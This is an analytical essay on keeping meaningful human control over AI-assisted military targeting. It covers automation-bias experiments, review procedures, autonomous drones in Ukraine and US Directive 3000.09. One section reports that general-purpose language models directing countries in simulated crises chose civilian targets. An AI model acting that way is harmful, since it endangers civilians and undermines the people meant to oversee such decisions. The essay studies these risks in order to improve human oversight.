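Besides adding another alert, which might not have saved the school in Minab, designers and commanders can change when reviewers see a recommendation, how long they have to review it, how they train and what a weapon can attack after launch. Researchers have tested most of these changes on students, radiologists and online volunteers, and even some of the military simulations used students.

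### Showing the machine's reasons

An operator who can see why a software agent recommends something may notice a flaw in its reasoning. Barnes and colleagues describe the model that the US Army Research Laboratory uses to design displays that explain an agent's recommendations. The model's three levels cover what the agent is doing, its reasons, and the outcome it predicts.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, used the laboratory's convoy simulation to test whether people judge an agent's suggestions better when it gives reasons. Sixty people guided three vehicles through a town while watching for enemies. The agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong, and messages from a commander helped participants spot the errors. People who saw only the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Those who also saw a short reason accepted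 1.14. A third group, who saw the reason and further, ambiguous detail, accepted 2.65. The reasons made little difference in a second experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route.

Two later experiments had less encouraging results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose drones for 200 missions, with an aid that was right three-quarters of the time. The fuller display showed how the aid had weighed the options. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices. The fuller display gave explanations and showed that an assessment from photographs agreed with one from the car's specifications.

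| Experiment | Setting | Right advice accepted, without and with reasons | Wrong advice rejected, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Military simulation | 93%, 91% | 46%, 81% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Military simulation with students | About 86%, 91% | 72%, 73% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Civilian task | 68%, 77% | 44%, 35% |

The convoy participants probably did well because they could check the agent's reason against the commander's messages. If the agent proposed a detour around enemy activity and the commander had just reported none there, the mistake was obvious. The car buyers had no similar way to check the advice. Mishra and colleagues had also chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated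 it as if it did. A targeting officer could make the same mistake by taking three matching entries from one database as confirmation.

Pointing reviewers to the evidence may be safer than giving them a written argument. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a civilian experiment with tutors and online volunteers, the AI's written reasoning made people rely more on its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. For someone reviewing a target, the equivalent of highlighting would be a link to the relevant moment in the original video.

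Soldiers' preferences may be a poor guide to which display to buy. In the first convoy experiment, the people who saw short reasons accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but gave the agent the lowest usability scores.

### Showing how confident the machine is

Confidence scores are meant to direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half their students a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident" (right 90 per cent of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60 per cent of the time). The labels did not improve performance overall. Students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident", but only 64 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". They also rejected more good advice when it was labelled "somewhat confident".

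Tatasciore and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on how pilots deal with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence displays reduced automation bias. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only a quarter of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Army studies of uncertainty displays also had mixed results. Barnes and colleagues report that these displays helped people reject wrong plans in a simulated base defence, but had no clear advantage in experiments with a small infantry robot.

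The score can also be wrong for the same reason as the label, as it was for the lorry carrying water pipes. A reviewer might learn more from the program's record in similar conditions, for example that it was wrong about nine of the last 60 "launchers" in towns. To compile that record, someone has to find out what the 60 vehicles really were.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who identifies the vehicle before seeing the label cannot anchor on the label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think. One had people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, as the West Point cadets had to. Among 199 online participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. The designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work, and participants gave the worst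 ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

Offering a choice of answers is a weaker remedy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two best answers to difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the model answered correctly. On the 76 it got wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. These were civilian tasks, but an officer choosing between two proposed targets may similarly overlook that both could be wrong.

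Designers can also leave part of an explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in civilian tasks, where 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected short texts.

A drawback of judging first is that people may defend a wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 civilians and an AI. The more confident people were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after the analysis controlled for who was right. A confident reviewer who mistakes a lorry for a launcher might therefore overrule a program that has identified it correctly. An army could guard against this by holding the strike whenever the reviewer and the program disagree, whichever of them thinks the target is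 military. It would then lose some real targets while staff resolved the disagreement.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of a program's errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of the errors will get past both. But if the second person sees the first one's approval and misses 70 per cent of the errors that the first one missed, 14 per cent will get past both. If both rely on the same misleading image, the second review may catch almost none of the errors that the first one missed.

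Breast screening offers a civilian comparison, since two radiologists often read each scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women's scans, after either an AI or a human had given a first opinion. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a human. Even so, final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI went first, partly because it made more mistakes than the human first readers.

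These radiologists could see the first opinion. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, in which the AI replaces one of the two readers and works independently. In targeting, an analyst and a program could likewise classify a vehicle separately, and a third person could examine any disagreement. This takes more staff. One well-founded objection should be enough to stop the strike, because under a majority vote two people who had seen only the drone's image could overrule the one who knew about the water project.

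### Practice with faulty systems

Warning people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even though they had been told the system was unreliable.

Experience gives uneven protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent, and that of the most experienced from 82 to 46 per cent. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a different result from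 a study of nine readers. False AI marks on brain scans strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but did not change how many scans the most experienced readers considered normal.

Instructors can instead let trainees experience the failures. In a 2008 experiment that Puscas cites, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with a decision aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate the risk. This was also a civilian task. The result fits the older finding that people watch a system more closely when its reliability varies.

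The faults used in training have to resemble those of the real system. A crew that practises only with absurd errors, such as a bus labelled as a tank, will learn little about plausible ones, such as a tractor under a camouflage net labelled as a tank. Instructors should also include cases where the program looks wrong but is right, or trainees may learn to reject every recommendation. If half the recommendations in training are wrong, trainees may expect far more errors than they will meet in service and stop checking after a month without any.

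Refresher sessions could deal with that last problem. Airport security staff already see fictitious weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of real bags. An army could similarly insert false nominations into a reviewer's queue, as long as no weapon could receive them. If a reviewer handles 50 nominations a day, five false ones would add about a tenth to the work.

Training is harder when the software changes, and crews may need new practice cases after each significant update. Deveraux proposes certifying operators of autonomous weapons through evaluated, simulated missions. The certificate would be better evidence of skill if operators had to catch faults to earn it and if it expired when the software changed.

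### Enough time to refuse

At a 2023 panel on decision-support systems, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether the law of war sets a speed limit by requiring human judgment (Woodcock 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). The law does not specify a review time, but a commander can decide how long a proper review takes and limit the number of targets staff consider accordingly.

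The rough limit from the navy missile experiment, 70 per cent busy time, would allow each person 42 minutes of review an hour. If a review takes six minutes, one person can handle seven nominations an hour, and an eighth has to wait. The limit comes from supervising missiles in flight, so an army would need to test it with its own reviewers.

A minimum review time does not make reviewers think, because they can wait for the timer to run out. Refusing also has to be as easy as approving. If a rejection requires a written justification and a call to an impatient superior, while an approval takes one click, tired staff will tend to approve. Puscas cites research for a similar point, that an organisation's culture should not discourage operators from questioning a system.

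For a planned strike, the safest default is for the system not to attack if the operator doesn't respond. That default would be disastrous for a ship seconds from being hit by a missile, so its crew has to exercise most of its control earlier.

### Limits set before launch

Staff can decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and when it must abort. Deveraux proposes a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Commanders could also rule out attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. A stricter rule would allow only targets that are easy to distinguish, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, but Deveraux thinks this would make the weapons much less useful.

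A time limit matters because the chance of meeting the wrong object grows during the mission. If such objects arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of meeting at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Here r is the average number of civilian vehicles per hour that enter the area and that the weapon would mistake for targets, t is the length of the mission in hours, and e is about 2.718. If one such vehicle enters every ten hours, r is 0.1, and the chance is about 5 per cent for a half-hour mission and 63 per cent for a ten-hour one. Halving the area might roughly halve r. The calculation fails if traffic changes suddenly, for example when families start to flee along the road.

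Abort conditions can cover some of these changes. A weapon could break off its attack if its sensors give conflicting readings, smoke blocks its view or it finds twenty vehicles where planners expected four. According to Deveraux, the Pentagon's directive already requires a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits to get new instructions from a person, or else return or destroy itself. This requirement burdens units with poor communications, but without it, an enemy who jams the link could leave the weapon operating unsupervised.

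Limits set before launch can replace live supervision if civilians are very unlikely to enter the area during the mission, the target is hard to confuse with anything else, and the weapon reliably stays within those limits. In a 2018 paper that Deveraux quotes, the United States gave the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, which it compared to artillery fired at the same area. A short attack on warships far from shipping lanes might also qualify. Missile defence is a harder case, because the software that misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile also had limits on its targets, but they were far too broad.

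Such limits cannot replace supervision if the attack's lawfulness depends on something that may change without the weapon detecting it. A drone may stay inside the right district and recognise the right warehouse, yet fail to detect that families moved in after launch. In such cases, someone needs current information and a way to stop the attack. If the link fails, the weapon should abort the attack.

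### Language-model assistants

A language model can give a planner a page of fluent argument instead of a label and a score. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American military programmes that use such models. One is Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to draft plans and compare courses of action.

An AI's answer may mix reported facts, reasonable inferences and an invented detail, all in the same confident tone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that across five civilian experiments, access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. People gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy made them more willing to admit ignorance, but they still did so far less often than people without AI. An officer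 with such advice might approve a target when they would otherwise have asked for another look.

The paper suggests that people may rely on fluent wording instead of weighing the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern about medicine plausible but found no study that tested it directly. So there is stronger evidence that AI advice suppresses doubt than that fluent wording is the reason.

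Models can also affect which options a commander considers. Drinkall had three general-purpose models direct countries in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose some civilian targets. The average ranged from 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for Llama 3.1. Newer models have replaced these, and no human reviewed the choices, so the figures cannot predict how a staff with a current assistant would perform. But the gap between the models suggests that an army should test a model's targeting proposals before buying it.

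Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on generative AI. It found support for explanations that help people verify an answer, for first-person expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure") and for having the AI criticise its own answer. Self-criticism is the least reassuring of these for targeting, because a model may repeat its mistake when it reviews its own work. Links to sources are more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a civilian study, found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

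Checking the assistant's work uses up some of the time it saves. Suppose a summary of intelligence reports makes 20 claims and each takes a minute to check. If an analyst could have read the reports in half an hour, the assistant saves less than ten minutes. Staff could check only the claims that affect whether the target is military and who might be nearby, but they would first have to identify those claims.

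### Redesigning one approval

Suppose an army redesigns the screen that showed the drone's operator the lorry mislabelled as a rocket launcher. A review took one minute on the old screen. The new procedure has seven steps, and the time for each is an assumption.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software blocks nominations with outdated records or unresolved warnings | Staff ignore alerts | None for the reviewer |
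| 2. The reviewer watches unfiltered video without the label and records "launcher", "something else" or "cannot tell" | The label influences what the reviewer sees | 3 minutes |
| 3. The screen adds the label, the evidence for and against it with sources, and the program's recent errors | Details from one source look like separate confirmation | 2 minutes |
| 4. The reviewer asks a local unit or checks another sensor | All the evidence comes from the drone | 4 minutes |
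| 5. A second reviewer, who has done step 2 separately, compares answers with the first | Nobody notices one person's mistake | 1 minute |
| 6. The commander approves, rejects or holds the strike, and no answer means no attack | Delay or pressure leads to approval by default | 1 minute |
| 7. An operator checks the live picture and can still abort | The situation has changed since the review | 1 minute |

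Step 4 is the most likely to save the lorry, because a local unit may know about the water project. Three minutes of video might not show the workers loading the pipes, and a second reviewer could also mistake the pipes for launch tubes. The experiments tested changes like these separately, so the army would still have to test the whole procedure with its own crews.

The review now takes 12 minutes, long enough for a real launcher to drive away. If another staff member contacts the local unit during steps 2 and 3, the total falls to eight minutes. The drone can also follow the vehicle during the review. Dropping step 4 for urgent targets would also save four minutes, but it would remove the only check that does not depend on the drone.

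The larger drawback is that the new procedure needs more staff. Under the old procedure, one reviewer could handle 40 nominations in 40 minutes. Under the new one, each nomination takes ten minutes of the first reviewer's time and four of the second's. If each reviewer spends 42 minutes of every hour reviewing, handling 40 nominations an hour would take ten first reviewers and four second reviewers. With only one of each, the army could examine four nominations an hour and would have to leave the other 36 alone.

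## Would better machines make human control unnecessary?

Careful review takes staff time and makes an army miss some real targets. If a machine made fewer mistakes than its reviewers, review would also make the army's decisions worse. The case for leaving attacks to machines is strong for missile defence and some fixed targets, and much weaker for attacks among civilians.

### The case for delegation

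Even elite soldiers make terrible mistakes under stress. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours when intercepted radio messages, its snipers and its machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. Ramos allowed his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind that accident.

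The helicopter case comes from *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and the engineer who studied how many drones one operator can supervise. Cummings points out that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. A future missile might detect a child near the target in its last few seconds of flight and steer away, which she says is impossible under current forms of human control.

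Air defence often leaves too little time for a person to handle every step. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), so the fastest cover ten kilometres in a minute. The article describes a Ukrainian interceptor that shot down a slower Shahed drone in a combat trial. An operator made the decision to attack by selecting the target with one click, and the system automated 95 per cent of the engagement. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* points out that an attacker can send more drones than operators can deal with one by one. A crew facing a hundred drones may want to delegate the decision to attack to the system as well.

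Jamming gives armies another reason to delegate control to machines. Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, and both sides in Ukraine jam the signal. In 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most units' hit rate had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, and new pilots' to as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent with AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. If a rule required pilots to keep control until impact, jamming would defeat many attacks on lawful targets, and some of those drones would crash in places nobody had chosen.

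### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

In most AI-guided attacks, a person still chooses the target and the software completes the flight. The drone locks onto the target's image in its camera and keeps flying towards it if the pilot loses contact (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones began using this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and drones with a range of about 150 miles did so in 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports a tenfold increase in successful AI-guided strikes since the start of 2026 and maintains that a human decides on each strike (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*).

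Even this arrangement can leave part of the selection to software. A Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marked a point two or three kilometres away, it would adjust to the car. That helps when there is only one car on the road, but if there are several, the software might select the wrong one.

It is harder to tell who selects the targets of the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, but that capability does not show how often a person had already chosen the target.

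A few drones seem to have made the final choice of target themselves. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe it was fully autonomous, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they sent no radio signals. Each carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The investigators think an operator programs this kind of drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and look there for an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

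If they are right, a person chose the petrol station and the drone chose what to hit there, so "fully autonomous" may overstate how much the drone decided. The Insider reports that the drone never reached a tank because it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. It quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who calls this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Better target recognition would not have prevented the crash or made the petrol station a lawful target.

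Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a drone maker's account of a test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters, set to destroy everything they encountered, killed two Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. This fits poorly with the ministry's assurance that a human decides on each strike, unless the ministry counts the decision to launch as a decision to strike.

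Drones that jamming cannot stop can still be inaccurate. Ukrainian jamming protects Kyiv from Shaheds that depend on GPS or radio control. Shaheds with autonomous guidance still get through and hit the city practically "at random", a presidential adviser said in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, published in December 2026.

### Certifying the weapon before use

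Cummings thinks requiring meaningful human control often means giving people tasks they will probably get wrong. She would instead require "meaningful human certification" in two layers.

In the first layer of Cummings's proposal, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the second, the manufacturer and the armed forces must prove that the weapon can find that target and comply with the rules of engagement. If targets move or appear suddenly, the weapon must identify them and respond to unexpected events significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. It must also be protected against hacking. Cummings argues that armed forces would have a duty to use a weapon that met this standard.

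She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets it for buildings and bridges on well-mapped ground. A pilot attacking the same building has to look for civilians while flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles. In her view, people exercise the most meaningful control over such an attack when they approve the target, often days earlier.

Her own example of a failure shows how much depends on that approval. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The bomb was guided by GPS, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers had missed the error. The attack on the school in Minab was probably similar. Certifying the weapon would not have prevented either attack, so her proposal still requires careful human review, but at an earlier stage.

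In 2019, Cummings did not think weapons that relied on machine learning could pass. Vision software of the time could misidentify a school bus lying on its side, and engineers did not know how to predict such errors. Drones can now hit moving vehicles unaided, but hitting a vehicle is easier than establishing that it is a lawful target.

In Ukraine's 2026 trial, each drone had to detect a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without manual control. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts, and six of seven companies did. A drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. This may be a sensible way to choose equipment quickly in a war, but the ministry's description mentions no civilian vehicles, so the trial apparently did not measure whether the drones could tell them from military ones.

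Showing that errors are rare takes far more trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because a weapon with exactly that error rate would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would also have to test people on the same task, since Cummings's standard compares the weapon with people.

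### An enemy who changes the test

Those 3,000 trials are informative only if the battlefield resembles the test range, and an enemy has good reason to make the two differ. The computer scientist David Parnas made this argument in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on computing for President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Jon Lindsay revisits it in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Parnas argued that engineers have to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys when they write the software, but the enemy can change some of these "on the day of battle", and nobody can test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, but a nuclear missile attack would be over within 90 minutes, leaving no time for such repairs.

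Supporters of delegation can reply that decoys and camouflage fool people too, and that a machine should be compared with a person facing the same new trick. The war in Ukraine also differs from the one Parnas feared. It has lasted for years, and armies use thousands of AI-guided drones a month, so engineers can study the failures and correct the software.

This reply is more convincing about hitting targets than about avoiding mistaken attacks. A unit soon notices if its drones start missing tanks, but it may never learn that a van they hit was carrying a family. Each correction also changes the weapon that the testers certified, so a certificate would have to specify the conditions it covers and expire when the software or the enemy's methods changed significantly. In missile defence, an enemy's decoy usually makes the defender waste an interceptor, provided no friendly or civilian aircraft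 are nearby. In a town, an enemy who hides launchers under the tarpaulins that farmers use can cause the weapon to attack farmers.

### Deciding what an attack is worth

Suppose a program correctly estimates that a vehicle is almost certainly a rocket launcher and that a strike would kill two bystanders. Someone still has to decide whether destroying the launcher justifies those deaths. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) call the first task "prediction", which means filling in missing information from available data, and the second "judgment", which means deciding what outcomes are worth. In Lindsay's example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

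Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable, because every additional prediction needs someone to decide what to do about it. They divide military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon mistakes its target |
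| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Better sensors can move a task from the right-hand column to the left, but they do not make the judgment easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) likewise expects that AI will improve planning and short-term forecasts but will not be reliable for judgment.

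But people can often make the judgment in advance, as Goldfarb and Lindsay accept. A commander who orders a battery to shoot down every ballistic missile heading for a city has made one judgment that covers them all. In the economic research behind their argument, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends largely on whether it lets people automate the whole decision.

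Advance judgment works less well if the value of a target changes from case to case. One launcher may be about to fire at a crowded shelter while another has broken down and is waiting for a tow. A rule that permits up to two civilian deaths applies equally to both. The commander could add rules for broken launchers, shelters and so on, but cannot foresee every combination.

A language model could now write a plausible assessment of each case, but the models Drinkall tested in simulated crises differed widely in how often they chose civilian targets. An army that selected one of them to make such decisions would also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how much harm to accept.

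### Killing without a human decision

Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. On their view, a person's life is too important to end without another person having considered its value, which a pattern-matching program cannot do. Ramos writes that computers "mechanistically dehumanize targets" because they process arrays of pixels and do not see a child or a rifle.

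Someone who believes that a human must consider each person's life before taking it should object to much of the killing that people already approve. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates without considering each person there, and an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has hardly considered that person's life either. Insisting on a human decision could also lead to more deaths. If a certified weapon would kill five bystanders where a human crew would kill ten, using the crew would kill five more people, and Cummings thinks it would be more ethical to launch the weapon.

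An opponent can consistently accept both consequences, and accuracy tests cannot settle the disagreement. But the objection mainly concerns weapons that attack people. It hardly applies to software that shoots down missiles or uncrewed drones, which is also where the case for delegation is strongest. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

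His own mistake happened in that kind of combat, so it doesn't show that people judge such situations well. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. That would be a reason to give people better information first, and then decide whether to replace them.

### Who takes the blame?

A human supervisor can also be present mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the legal and moral blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the operator. *Moral crumple zones*, an Observer newspaper column about her idea, applies it to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in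 an Uber self-driving car. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shooting was in a similar position.

Supporters of human control need to do more than require a person to approve each attack. If that person lacks the time, information or power to refuse, the rule still provides someone to punish and may shield the commanders and designers who created the problem. An army could test whether blaming the operator is fair by giving other trained crews the same screen and the same few seconds to decide. If most of them make the same mistake, investigators should examine the system before they punish the operator.

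Supporters of delegation have a different problem, the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong attack. Removing the supervisor removes a scapegoat but doesn't close this gap. Cummings's proposal would partly close it, because identifiable people would certify the target and the weapon. She also wants to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. But testers who did their job properly may not deserve blame if the enemy invents a decoy a month later that fools the weapon.

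Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to investigate. Experts could still examine the code and terrain images in the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia because the drone's computer was not encrypted. They learned what the drone was looking for, but such evidence does not identify the officer who sent it. For its own attacks to be open to investigation, an army would have to record who approved the target, which software version the weapon carried and what conditions its certificate covered.

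### When a reviewer helps

Whether to keep a human reviewer depends partly on arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations rejected | Right nominations rejected | Attacks that go ahead | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Careful | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |
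| Hasty | 10 of 100 (10%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 972 | 90 (9.3%) |

The careful reviewer prevents 60 wrong attacks but also makes the army miss 180 real targets. With the hasty reviewer, the army misses few real targets, but the results are almost as bad as with no reviewer. Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a person must approve every attack.

The share of wrong attacks falls only if the reviewer rejects wrong nominations at a higher rate than right ones. If 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong and the reviewer rejected 20 per cent at random, 80 of the 800 resulting attacks would be wrong, which is still 10 per cent.

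Suppose engineers improve the program until only ten of its 1,000 nominations are wrong. The careful reviewer, still rejecting the same shares of wrong and correct nominations, prevents six wrong attacks and rejects 198 real targets. That is 33 real targets rejected for each wrong attack prevented, up from three. In practice the ratio may be even higher, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

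Better machines can thus make review do more harm than good, but when this happens depends on what is at stake. If the nominations are incoming missiles, the reviewer has let 198 of them through, and the crew should delegate the decision. Preventing six wrong attacks may well be worth the delay, however, if the nominations are vehicles parked beside apartment buildings and the army can find most of them again the next day.

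To make this choice with real figures, an army would have to measure in the field what share of wrong nominations its reviewers reject, and what share of correct ones. The overall rejection rate is not enough, because someone who rejected 24 per cent of nominations at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer. Experiments on how often people follow wrong advice give only a rough idea of the first share, because they are short and the advice in them is often wrong. The army would also have to investigate a sample of the targets its reviewers rejected, since otherwise it would rarely find out which of them were real.

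## What do current rules require, and can compliance be tested?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons requires them to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define an appropriate level. It does not require the military to measure what share of wrong target nominations its reviewers reject, although an army can measure this. An inspector could check the rule's more concrete requirements for screens, training and trials. Those requirements probably do not apply to Maven, the software that helped the US military choose targets in Iran.

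### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed to "allow" commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. Another clause requires them to use the weapons with appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither clause requires anyone to approve each attack.

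The directive does not always require a human in the loop, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the required judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can assess the area, decide to launch and let the weapon operate without further human input. Many people, including some inside the Pentagon, believe the directive always requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a defence official stated that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

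CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, adds that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The article argues against talking about "loops" because the term suggests constant oversight, which people do not have even over many conventional weapons.

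The official may still have been right about current practice. In July 2026, Just Security said it knew of no report that US forces had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, although the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. But commanders can change that practice without a change to the directive.

The rules for interfaces are more specific and require a weapon's screen to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The 2003 F/A-18 shooting shows why this matters, since the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" did not realise that a launcher in automatic mode would then fire. The armed services must also certify that operators have trained in what the system can do, and periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits, including what an enemy might do to it.

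The directive requires weapons to pass realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. If engineers change the software after the first operational trials, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The directive counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as possible causes of failure, so a manufacturer cannot treat operators' mistakes as outside its responsibility. However, it requires only that unintended attacks be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, and it sets no numerical limit.

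New autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This is the closest the directive comes to a test of whether control works. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

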